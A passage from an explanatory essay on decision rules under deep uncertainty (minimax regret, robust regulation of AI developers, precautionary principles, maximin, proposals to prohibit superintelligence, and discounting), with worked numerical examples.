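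### A climate policy chosen by regret

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) applies minimax regret to a much larger problem, how fast the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions. Models of the climate and the economy differ on how societies will grow, how the climate will respond, what cutting emissions will cost and how much damage warming will do. The study combines published answers to these four questions into 100 different models.

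For each model they calculated the emissions policy that would be best if that model were true, giving 100 candidates. They then ran every candidate in every model, 10,000 combinations, and recorded the regret. Within each model they averaged over uncertain numbers that have published probabilities, but they gave no probabilities to the models themselves.

The policy with the smallest maximum regret brings net emissions to zero by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the candidates reach net zero later, and 30% reach it only after 2100. Under the chosen policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 models and is 2.6°C in the worst one. Across all 10,000 combinations, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

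The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much carbon causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times as much if we compare only the worst cases. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy with the highest average welfare, treating all 100 models as equally likely. Under that policy, emissions reach zero nearly thirty years later than under the minimax regret policy.

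That gap may exaggerate the effect of caring about regret. When the researchers also ranked the candidates by average regret, the winner again reached zero in 2050. But if regret and welfare are on the same scale, the policy with the lowest average regret on any list also has the highest average welfare, because the best possible result in each future is the same whichever policy is chosen. (With the advisers' first probabilities, Release beats Stage by 7 on both measures.) The researchers calculated the policy with the highest average welfare separately, and it was not among the 100 candidates, so some of the thirty years may come from the choice of candidates.

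The study also leaves out climate tipping points, and its policies never change in response to new information. Few models of the cost of cutting emissions were available for it to use. A wider range might include futures in which rapid cuts are extremely expensive, which would raise the regret of the fast policy.

### Regulating a developer that knows more

An AI regulator is uncertain about both the technology and what its developer will learn about it. The developer will probably learn of dangers first, and may want to continue when the regulator would want to stop. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) looks for rules that would work tolerably well whatever the developer learned.

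In their model, a company decides how far to develop or deploy a technology and cannot go back. The technology is either beneficial, so that more of it is better, or harmful, so that more of it is worse. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm. It learns at least as much as the regulator does. The regulator can tax, subsidise or limit the technology, and chooses the rule φ that maximises

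min over F of E[V(φ, F)]

where F is the way the company learns and V is the regulator's payoff once the company has responded to the rule. In other words, the regulator assumes that the company will learn in whatever way turns out worst for society, and picks the rule with the best guarantee.

Under the best rule, the company can experiment without any tax on additional development until it reaches a hard quota. The regulator sets the quota at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now.

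To see why, take an example from the first version of the paper, in which Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the harm to society grows with the square of the scale (the numbers here are invented). If the technology is beneficial, the company and society both gain L, the scale of development. If it is harmful, the company loses L but society loses L + 0.05L². The chance that it is beneficial is 75%. The regulator's expected payoff is then

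0.75L − 0.25(L + 0.05L²)

which is highest at L = 20, where it equals 5. The quota is therefore 20.

If the company learns nothing new, it develops up to the quota and the regulator gets 5. If an early test exposes 40% of harmful technologies, the company stops at once when it gets bad news, and the regulator's expected payoff rises to 0.75 × 20 − 0.15 × 40 = 9. In general, what the company learns never leaves the regulator worse off. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so with no tax or subsidy to distort its choice, it stops short of the quota only on news that would make the regulator want to stop too. No rule can guarantee more than 5, because the company may learn nothing, and then the regulator can do no better than choose the scale itself.

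A plain tax has no such guarantee. Suppose the company pays 0.6 for each unit of scale and there is no quota. It will then develop the technology only if it thinks the chance of benefit is above 80%, so at 75% it does not. If it runs the early test and finds nothing wrong, the chance rises to 0.75 ÷ 0.90 = 83%, and the company develops the technology as far as it can. The table shows the regulator's expected payoff, excluding tax revenue.

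| | Company learns nothing | Early test, maximum scale 100 | Early test, maximum scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 20, no tax | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Tax of 0.6, no quota | 0 | −15 | −6,900 |

Under the tax, a little learning makes things worse, and the possible loss is unlimited. Raising the tax doesn't solve this. With any tax below 1, a company can be confident enough to go ahead while some chance of harm remains, and at a large enough scale that harm outweighs all the benefits. With a tax above 1, the company stays out even when it is certain that the technology is safe. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale would work, and a hard quota is the extreme case.

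Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term *weak optimism* for the dangerous case, in which the company is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. This can easily happen with technologies whose disasters are rare and sudden, because every month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident. The difference in their attitudes to risk need not be large. In one example, the regulator's coefficient of risk aversion is 2. If the company's is 1.6, the worst-case loss under a plain tax levels off as the technology grows, but if it is 1.4, the loss grows without limit. The loss is unlimited only if harm outgrows benefit as the technology scales up, so the case for a hard quota is weaker if the harm has a ceiling.

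The regulator should adjust the quota as it learns, but only in response to its own beliefs. A company with excellent evidence of safety and a company that is only weakly optimistic will both ask for a higher quota, and the regulator cannot tell them apart by asking. Drug regulators already work this way, letting a company test a new drug on more people at each phase after examining the results for themselves. A regulator with little expertise of its own must therefore sometimes hold back a safe technology, so better testing by the regulator can benefit the company too.

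### Speed limits

A quota on scale assumes that people learn about a technology only by developing it further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds that they can also learn by letting time pass at the current scale, since some side effects appear only after years of use, however few the users. Expanding faster gives information sooner but risks spreading something harmful that nobody can withdraw.

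The rule with the best worst case is then an *adaptive speed limit*. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale, following the path it would choose itself given its current information, and raises it faster or slower as new information arrives. The company may always go more slowly. If it does, it has either seen bad news or wants to keep the chance to stop later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator is then at least as well off on average as if the company had gone as fast as the limit allowed.

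They also prove that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only rule that both has the best guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it partway through. Other rules with the same guarantee reward the company for moving closer to the limit. A regulator who had promised such a reward would later want to cancel it, because a company with bad news would be more likely to stop without it. A company that foresaw this would not believe the promise.

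The guarantee covers whatever the company might learn, but it depends on the regulator's starting probability. In the example above, the quota is 13 if the chance of benefit is 70%, 20 if it is 75% and 30 if it is 80%. The regulator's advisers had trouble with differences of that size. The model also has no equivalent of the unsafe rival. It treats competition only as a reason for companies to take more risks, and no quota would apply to a developer in another country. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also warn that robustness is often a poor guide to policy, but defend it here because the worst case is plausible and very bad.

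### Whether probabilities come back in

Mogensen and Thorstad question whether robustness avoids probabilities nobody can justify, as its advocates say it does. The fact that a water plan fails in 120 out of 200 futures is informative only if each future counts for about the same, and counting them equally looks very much like calling them equally probable. An analyst who doubled the number of dry futures in the sample would make the same plan look worse.

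One way out is to count probability estimates instead of futures, and to call a policy robust if its expected value is acceptable under most of the estimates that fit the evidence. But "most" still requires weighting the estimates, and the statistician Leonard Savage argued that such weights reduce to a single probability. A regulator who gives equal weight to a 10% and a 15% chance of lasting harm is in effect using 12.5%. If the extra probability of harm is again taken from the benign state, Release would have a higher expected value than Stage, 50.5 to 48.25.

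Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that if the evidence is too thin to support any single probability, no estimate is correct, so the weight on an estimate cannot be the chance that it is correct. They are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because advocates often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The reply does not help an analyst who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

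The objection doesn't apply to minimax regret or to a requirement to stay above −50 in every state, because neither rule involves counting. But under both rules, a far-fetched future can determine the choice as easily as a likely one. Release has a regret of 190 in the harmful state, whether that state's probability is 10% or one in a million.

### Why settle for good enough

A robust satisficer looks for acceptable policies, but it is not obvious why anyone should settle for those. The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s, was thinking of people who come across their options one at a time and save effort by stopping at the first good one. That reason doesn't apply to an analyst who can see all the options at once. Taken literally, the rule could even allow a policy that some other policy beats in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad propose using the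 threshold of acceptability only to rule policies out, and choosing among the rest on other grounds.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defence of robust satisficing in the theory of voting. They treat each probability estimate as a voter. If every voter backs only the policy it ranks best, similar policies can split the vote. A carbon tax with 40% support loses to a mix of taxes and subsidies with 60%, but it wins if the analyst lists two versions of the mix and each gets 30%. Letting voters approve every policy they find acceptable avoids this problem, and robust satisficing does roughly that. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that the defence is incomplete, because other voting methods might do better still without any threshold for acceptability.

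The same reasoning counts against regret, which depends on the list of options. Suppose someone proposes that the regulator make the new AI system compulsory in all public services. This would yield 280 if the system is benign, −400 if it is harmful, the same as Hold in the mixed state, and the same as Release if the rival moves first. Its largest regret is 400, so a regulator using minimax regret would reject it. But the possible 280 raises Stage's largest regret to 204, while Release's stays at 190, so this reckless option, though rejected, changes the regulator's choice from Stage to Release. With a fixed threshold of −50, the regulator would still choose Stage.

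Lempert and other developers of the method have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they rejected. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that irrelevant options don't affect how policies are ranked. They think this is especially important when the aim is to avoid catastrophe, because a catastrophe is just as bad even if every other policy would have led to it.

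Using a fixed threshold is difficult because someone has to choose it, and computation can't settle what the regulator ought to want. A threshold of −50 puts avoiding disaster first, while a threshold of 20 favors good results in as many states as possible. If the regulator accepts only totals of 20 or more, Release passes in three of the four states, Stage in two and Hold in none.

### Which futures to include

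The results also depend on which futures the analysts include. If they delete the harmful state from the regulator's table, Release has the smallest maximum regret, at 6. Suppose they instead keep it and add a fifth state, in which the harm stays hidden until everyone is using the system, so staging catches none of it. In that state, Release would score −190, Stage −194 and Hold 0. The maximum regrets become 190 for Release, 194 for Stage and 150 for Hold, so a regulator using minimax regret would hold the system back.

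Analysts can reduce this problem by searching widely and by asking a plan's opponents to suggest futures in which it would fail, but they cannot test a plan against a danger that nobody has thought of. They also cannot include every future that anyone can imagine, because almost any policy fails in some conceivable future. They have to leave out the futures they consider too implausible, which already involves a rough judgement of probability.

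## Taking precautions against the worst outcomes

A regulator can also begin with the worst outcome and ask what would prevent it. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. German environmental policy adopted an early form in the mid-1970s, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), reported that at least fourteen international documents contained a version of it. Supporters often cite asbestos, which regulators did little about for years because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time the proof came, it was too late to prevent much of the damage.

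### Harm, evidence and response

Precautionary principles usually have three parts: a harm condition (how bad the threat must be), a standard of evidence (how much reason there must be to believe in it) and a response. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), treats all three as adjustable. One version would ban any activity that might do irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of the harm before replacing the activity with a feasible alternative, if one exists.

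Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* is a well-known weak version of the precautionary principle. When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off "cost-effective measures", but Principle 15 does not require them to take any particular measure.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Under their version, people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

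The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out that innovators who bear the burden of proof would have to prove safety only to some agreed standard, not beyond all doubt. Moving the burden to them also changes their incentives to test their products. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker may prefer not to test it. The law professor Richard Stewart distinguishes four types of precautionary principle. The strictest, the *prohibitory* version, bans an activity that might do substantial harm unless its proponents show that it presents no appreciable risk.

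Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle but considers them a truism, since no sensible government waits for certainty. Steel thinks they rule out more than waiting for certainty. He argues that if uncertainty is not allowed to block action, governments can't rely on methods that give no answer when probabilities are unknown, and cost-benefit analysis sometimes fails in this way.

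### Choosing by the worst case

One precise rule for taking precautions is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is a poor rule for general use. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defended maximin for cases that meet four conditions:

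1. Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
2. The decision-makers care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Without reliable probabilities, decision-makers cannot calculate an expected value. The third condition gives them a reason to avoid the risky options, and the second means they lose little by doing so. The fourth keeps them from basing every decision on far-fetched disasters.

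The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the regulator's table, Release yields 34 units more than Stage if the system is benign, and most regulators would want that gain. The economist Jonathan Aldred suggests that the condition can still hold if some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. But then lasting harm would not belong on the same scale as the benefits, so scoring it as −200 would be a mistake.

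Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. On Steel's reading, they require a precaution that is sure to prevent the catastrophe and means giving up very little. Many rules would recommend that precaution, so the case doesn't favor maximin over the others, and it doesn't show what to do when precautions require larger sacrifices. The rules also agree in the regulator's table, where Stage is the best choice even if the regulator treats the four states as equally likely (23.5, against 0 for Release and −25 for Hold).

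*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. The first is that people who lack precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable. The second is that people may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Better forecasts weaken only the first reason.

Sunstein has become more sympathetic to maximin in special cases. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive when nobody can assign probabilities or when extreme disasters are unusually likely. Even then, it may be a mistake if prevention is very costly or gives up a chance of extraordinary benefits. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) adds that AI may be a case where nobody can assign probabilities, and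 describes the essay's conclusion as a "mildly desperate" request for help, especially from decision theorists.

### Ruin and fat tails

Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors defended precaution in 2014 with an argument about repeated gambles. They called for precaution when an action risks *ruin*, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. A society that survives one gamble usually takes another, so the risks compound. If each gamble carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over 1,000 gambles is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the gambles continue. Since ruin also ends all future gains, they concluded that no benefit can justify running such risks repeatedly, and that innovators must show that they are not doing so. They applied this argument to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to nuclear power on a modest scale,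 because they thought its accidents would stay local.

The argument assumes that the risks do not shrink. If the first gamble has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin and each later one is half as risky as the last, the total chance never exceeds 1 in 500, however many gambles there are. A society that learns to make its technologies safer might therefore accept some early risk. Refusing a technology can also increase the risk of ruin if it would have protected people from a pandemic or an asteroid. In that case both choices carry a risk of ruin, and the argument doesn't show which to prefer.

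The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about climate change in 2009, while still using expected value. Imagine a series of possible disasters, each ten times worse than the last. If each is also a hundred times less likely, the worst ones add almost nothing to the expected loss. If each is only ten times less likely, they all add the same amount, and the total has no limit. A distribution in which extreme events are this common has a *fat tail*.

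Weitzman showed how limited data can produce one. Write future consumption as e^Y, where Y is uncertain. Under a standard assumption about how much less people value extra consumption as they get richer, one extra unit in the future has an expected value proportional to

E[e^(−ηY)]

where η measures how quickly that value falls. If Y follows a bell curve and economists know its spread, the result is finite. If they have to estimate the spread from limited data, Y instead follows a distribution with fatter tails (Student's t). As Y falls, its probability then shrinks more slowly than e^(−ηY) grows, so the expected value is infinite. Taken literally, people today should give up almost everything to guarantee a little more consumption after a catastrophe.

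Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. There must be some limit to how much people can lose, but the right policy then depends heavily on where that limit is, which nobody knows. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the result also depends on assuming that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Without that assumption, extreme outcomes still deserve attention, but they don't necessarily outweigh everything else.

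### When precaution forbids every option

Sunstein defines strong precaution as strictly regulating anything that might endanger people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. His main objection is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. In 2001 the American government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, keeping the old limit might kill over a hundred people a year. The new limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives. Sunstein argues that spending on that scale can itself harm people's health, so strong precaution counts against both limits.

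People overlook this, in Sunstein's view, because they notice some risks more than others. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The regulator's advisers could make the same mistake by worrying about their own country's system and forgetting the unsafe rival:

| | Worst total if the rival is left out | Worst total if the rival is included |
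|---|---|---|
| Release | −190 | −190 |
| Stage | −34 | −34 |
| Hold | 0 | −100 |

Under maximin, they would choose Hold if they leave the rival out and Stage if they include it. Maximin at least always yields a choice, whereas a rule that forbids any option that could lead to a total below −20 would forbid all three.

Defenders of precaution reply that most versions apply only to severe harm, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. If only totals below −50 count as severe, Stage is allowed. This reply answers Sunstein when one danger is clearly greater, but not when both options might end in catastrophe.

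Steel rejects several other replies. Requiring a minimum level of evidence does not help when the evidence for the precaution's own dangers also meets that level. The philosopher Per Sandin suggests considering only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent. On this view, a surgeon who gives antibiotics before an operation is taking a precaution against infection, even if the drugs encourage resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria. Arguing that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it does not help either, because a government that imposes a regulation is also acting and can cause harm.

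Steel's own answer is that precautions must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions. To apply these requirements, the regulator sets a safety target and then looks for the weakest standard of evidence that still produces a consistent recommendation.

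With a target of −50, the mere possibility of a worse result rules out Release and Hold, leaving only Stage. With a target of −20, mere possibility rules out every option, so the regulator has to require stronger evidence before ruling one out. Suppose laboratory tests suggest the new system is harmful, while the rival is only a conjecture. A version that requires some scientific evidence would then rule out Release and Stage but allow Hold. If there were also good evidence of the rival, the regulator would have to require even stronger evidence or accept a lower target.

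Steel's approach avoids paralysis by accepting that the precautionary principle cannot settle every decision. For example, if no version of the principle could consistently have recommended invading Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify the invasion. Steel's approach also makes decisions depend on comparing the evidence for different dangers, which is difficult when the dangers are decades away.

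### Dangers nobody has described

Nobody can collect evidence about a danger they have not thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) shows how such dangers could still justify precaution. Dominitz and Manski add a *residual state*, r, to the list of described states to cover everything else. Each state s has a weight μ(s) between 0 and 1 for how fully the decision-maker counts it as possible. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1, so a regulator can take the residual state more seriously without taking any other state less seriously.

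Nobody knows the payoffs in the residual state, but the regulator may be able to say that the safe option would do better there than the risky one by at least δ₁ and at most δ₂. If the regulator adds up the weighted payoffs, the safe option is the better choice when

μ(r) × δ₁ ≥ Σ μ(s) × (risky option's payoff − safe option's payoff)

where the sum covers the described states. Using the advisers' first probabilities as weights, Release leads Stage by 7 in those states. Suppose the residual state has a weight of 0.1, and Stage would do better there by between 40 and 300. This adds between 4 and 30 to Stage's side, so the comparison has no clear winner.

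Weighted minimax regret does give the regulator an answer, which is to pick Stage. Release's largest weighted regret compared with Stage is 0.1 × 300 = 30, in the residual state, while Stage's compared with Release is 0.6 × 34 = 20.4, in the benign state. Without the residual state, the regulator would have picked Release.

Precaution does better in the model because of the assumption that surprises will hurt the risky option more. That assumption is often reasonable, but surprises can hurt cautious options too. If the advisers had never thought of the unsafe rival, it would have been part of the residual state, and Hold, the most cautious option, would have suffered most from it. Dominitz and Manski leave open whether real decision-makers will find these weights useful, but they plan to study this.

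### Thresholds that nobody can apply

Another approach is to take precautions once the probability of harm passes a threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) argues that this fails when the probability itself is deeply uncertain. For example, some philosophers recommend inexpensive protections for any AI system with a significant chance of being able to suffer. But researchers disagree about which signs of consciousness to look for, how much each should count and whether any of them apply to machines, so their estimates of that chance have a wide margin of error. If the threshold falls within that margin, nobody can say with confidence whether a system needs protection.

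Refusing to build any system whose consciousness is uncertain doesn't avoid the problem, because people also disagree about how uncertain it is. Some confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, and others don't. McClelland proposes asking the easier question of whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Developers could then avoid building systems with such states.

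The regulator's advisers have the same difficulty. They cannot tell a 10% chance of lasting harm from a 15% chance, and Stage becomes the better option than Release at a point between the two. A threshold is still usable when every credible estimate falls on the same side of it, even if the estimates are far apart.

### The case for prohibiting superintelligence

The largest precaution anyone has proposed for AI is a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported developing it. Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of that year. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a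 month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns the idea into a draft treaty. They presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, and Soares leads it.

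| | Harm condition | Standard of evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Harms ranging from lost jobs and freedoms to human extinction | No minimum probability; those who want to build it must first win over scientists and the public | Prohibition on development |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Human extinction | An argument that extinction is the expected result of current methods | Worldwide halt |
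| Scher and colleagues | Human extinction, mainly from AI that people cannot control | "Even a 10% chance" is enough | Treaty limits on AI training and research, possibly for decades |

Yudkowsky and Soares hardly need a precautionary principle, because if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, an ordinary comparison of expected values also favors a ban. Their critics therefore mostly dispute the prediction. Scher and colleagues' argument can persuade people who are much less sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

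These are opinions, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts on such questions. Scher and colleagues can reply that the exact figure matters little, because governments already impose strict safeguards against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. By that standard, even a 0.1% chance of extinction might justify strong action. But lowering the threshold makes Steel's consistency requirement harder to satisfy, because the dangers of a ban may also exceed that threshold.

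The treaty would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Some models released by 2025 took four or five times as many. Runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (leading AI chips of 2023, worth about $500,000 in total) outside monitored facilities. Governments would restrict research on better training methods, because such research has cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. They could lift the limits once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and had agreed on methods that work, provided there were strong safeguards against misuse.

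Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would prevent beneficial uses of AI, end America's technological lead, put sensitive information at risk during inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that forgoing advanced AI would also lead to deaths.) They also admit that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers. They think the present course carries a greater risk of abuse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But if both courses could lead to permanent dictatorship, a strong precautionary principle would count against both, and the case for the treaty would depend on how the dangers compare.

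Others would slow AI development, but Scher and colleagues consider a halt the only acceptable response, and they want every country to join. A country that stopped alone would be like the regulator who chooses Hold and is exposed to the unsafe rival. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If a treaty stopped everyone, the rival column would disappear from the regulator's table, and Hold would be the maximin choice.

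*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) suggests that countries might agree to a halt out of self-interest. In its model of two rival states, pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold that depends on the gap between their capabilities. Governments would have to believe that a catastrophe could be worse than losing the race, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one.

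Even with a treaty, a government might build superintelligence in secret. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well inspections would prevent this. Leaders who suspected a secret project might have to decide whether to keep to the treaty or build superintelligence themselves.

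## Giving distant consequences less weight

Maximin and minimax regret give a harm fifty years away as much weight as the same harm tomorrow. Economists usually give it less by applying a *discount rate*, the yearly rate at which the weight of a benefit or harm falls with each year of delay. At a rate ρ, something t years away has a weight of e^(−ρt). A harm a century from now therefore has 37% of its full weight at a rate of 1%, 5% at 3%, and less than 0.1% at 7%.

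A regulator who heavily discounts distant consequences hardly needs to know what will happen in a hundred years. This makes discounting appealing when forecasting is no longer possible, but whether it is justified depends on the reason for it.

### Four reasons to discount

The standard formula goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, on how much a nation should save. Suppose a society gives up one unit of consumption now so that people can have more later. As in Weitzman's argument about climate change, the value of an extra unit falls as people get richer and is proportional to c^(−η), where c is consumption. (If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.) If consumption grows at a rate g, people in t years will consume e^(gt) times as much as people today, and an extra unit will be worth only e^(−ηgt) times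 as much to them. If society is also impatient, and gives later welfare less weight at a yearly rate δ, the two effects multiply:

e^(−δt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

The discount rate is therefore

ρ = δ + ηg

This is the *Ramsey rule*. With δ at 1%, η at 1.5 and growth at 2%, it gives a rate of 4%.

The Ramsey rule adds a term for impatience (δ) to a term for rising wealth (ηg). People also discount because there may be nobody left to benefit. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant h, the chance that anyone is left after t years is e^(−ht), which adds h to the discount rate. Later events may also erase the effects of what we do now, which can raise the rate further.

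How much to discount depends on the reason for discounting. If future people will be richer, that is a reason to give less weight to their money and goods, but not to their pain, because a rich person's pain is as bad as a poor person's. The regulator's payoffs are in units of social value. If those units measure welfare, they already account for how rich people will be, so discounting for wealth would count it twice. The risk of extinction belongs in the discount rate only if the decision does not affect it. When a decision about AI could raise that risk, the regulator has to weigh the increase as one of the decision's harms.

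### Whether impatience is a good reason

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later welfare less weight just because it is later, and many philosophers agree. If the discount rate on welfare, δ, is 1% a year, one death today outweighs 148 deaths in 500 years. At 3%, it outweighs more than three million.

Economists argued about this after the British government published Nicholas Stern's review of climate change in 2006. Stern set δ at 0.1%, solely to account for the risk of extinction, and arrived at a discount rate of about 1.4%. William Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people earn on investments, which gave a rate of about 5.5%. Climate damage a century away counts for sixty times as much at Stern's rate as at Nordhaus's.

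Nordhaus's defenders say that a society using a discount rate lower than the market's will pass up investments that would have left its descendants better off. Stern's defenders reply that market rates show how living people trade off earlier and later parts of their own lives, and that people not yet born have no say in those rates.

Kenneth Arrow defended some impatience because he thought complete impartiality between generations was too demanding. In a simple economy where capital earns a constant return, a society with no impatience should save a fraction 1/η of its income. If η is 1.5, that is two thirds, and Arrow thought people could reasonably refuse to sacrifice so much for their descendants. This is a good argument against requiring enormous sacrifices, but a much weaker excuse for harming later generations, and the regulator is deciding whether to risk a lasting harm.

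### Why an uncertain rate falls over time

If nobody knows which discount rate is right, the obvious compromise is to use the average. In 1998 Martin Weitzman showed that this is a mistake. One should average the weights, and the effective rate then falls as the horizon gets longer. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%:

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
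|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.135 | almost 0 | 0.068 | 1.35% |

The effective rate is −(1/t) × ln(average weight). After a century, the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the average is about half the weight at 1%. The effective rate keeps falling toward 1%. At 200 years, a benefit counts for about 200 times as much as it would at a constant 4%.

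Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a very similar calculation gives the opposite answer. He asked how much a dollar invested today would have to pay back, rather than what a future dollar is worth today. Over a century, the invested dollar would grow to $2.72 at 1% or $1,097 at 7%. The average is about $550, equivalent to a yearly rate of 6.3%, and this rate rises toward 7% over longer periods.

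Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in 2010. Both calculations had averaged dollars across different futures without adjusting for how much a dollar would be worth to people in each. If capital earns 7%, people in a century will be far richer than if it earns 1%, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. Once both calculations account for this, they agree, and the discount rate falls toward the lowest possible one. In a simple economy with an η of 1, Weitzman's original figures are exactly right.

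The effective rate falls only if the uncertainty lasts. If the rate were drawn anew each year, as either 1% or 7%, the effective rate would stay just under 4%. The result also depends on how likely the low rate is. If the chance of 1% were 10% instead of 50%, the weight at 200 years would be a fifth as large. So a decision-maker using a falling rate still needs a probability that no one can check against a forecasting record.

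### The rates governments use

The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, adopted discount rates that fall over time. In the 2022 edition, the standard rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years and then falls in steps to 1% after 300 years. The initial 3.5% consists of 0.5% for impatience, 1% for catastrophes and other unpredictable risks, and 2% for rising wealth. When a decision would irreversibly shift a lot of wealth between generations, the Treasury also asks for a calculation that leaves out impatience.

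Rules from 2003 required US federal agencies to report the costs and benefits of regulations at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and let them add a lower rate when later generations would be affected. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a rate of 2%, declining in the long run. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the White House budget office to bring back the 2003 rules. Although no one had learned anything new about the next fifty years, the weight given to a harm fifty years away fell from 37% of its full size to 23% at the 3% rate, or 3% at the 7% rate.

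### When later events wash out the effects

Discounting for fading influence is compatible with caring just as much about people who live later. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) uses this discounting to test longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very distant future.

In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist can spend $1 million on public health in poor countries, which gives people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is research on preventing pandemics, which very slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. If the research makes the difference, its benefit continues until some later event cancels it. Humanity might die out anyway, or, if it had already died out, another civilization might have taken its place. From then on, the world is the same whatever the philanthropist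 did. If such events occur at a steady rate r, the expected value of the research is

p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and v(t) is the value of having a civilization in year t. The rate r works just like a discount rate.

Tarsney deliberately makes assumptions that are unfavorable to longtermism. One is that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, its chances of surviving would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows how rare the cancelling events must then be for the research to be the better choice.

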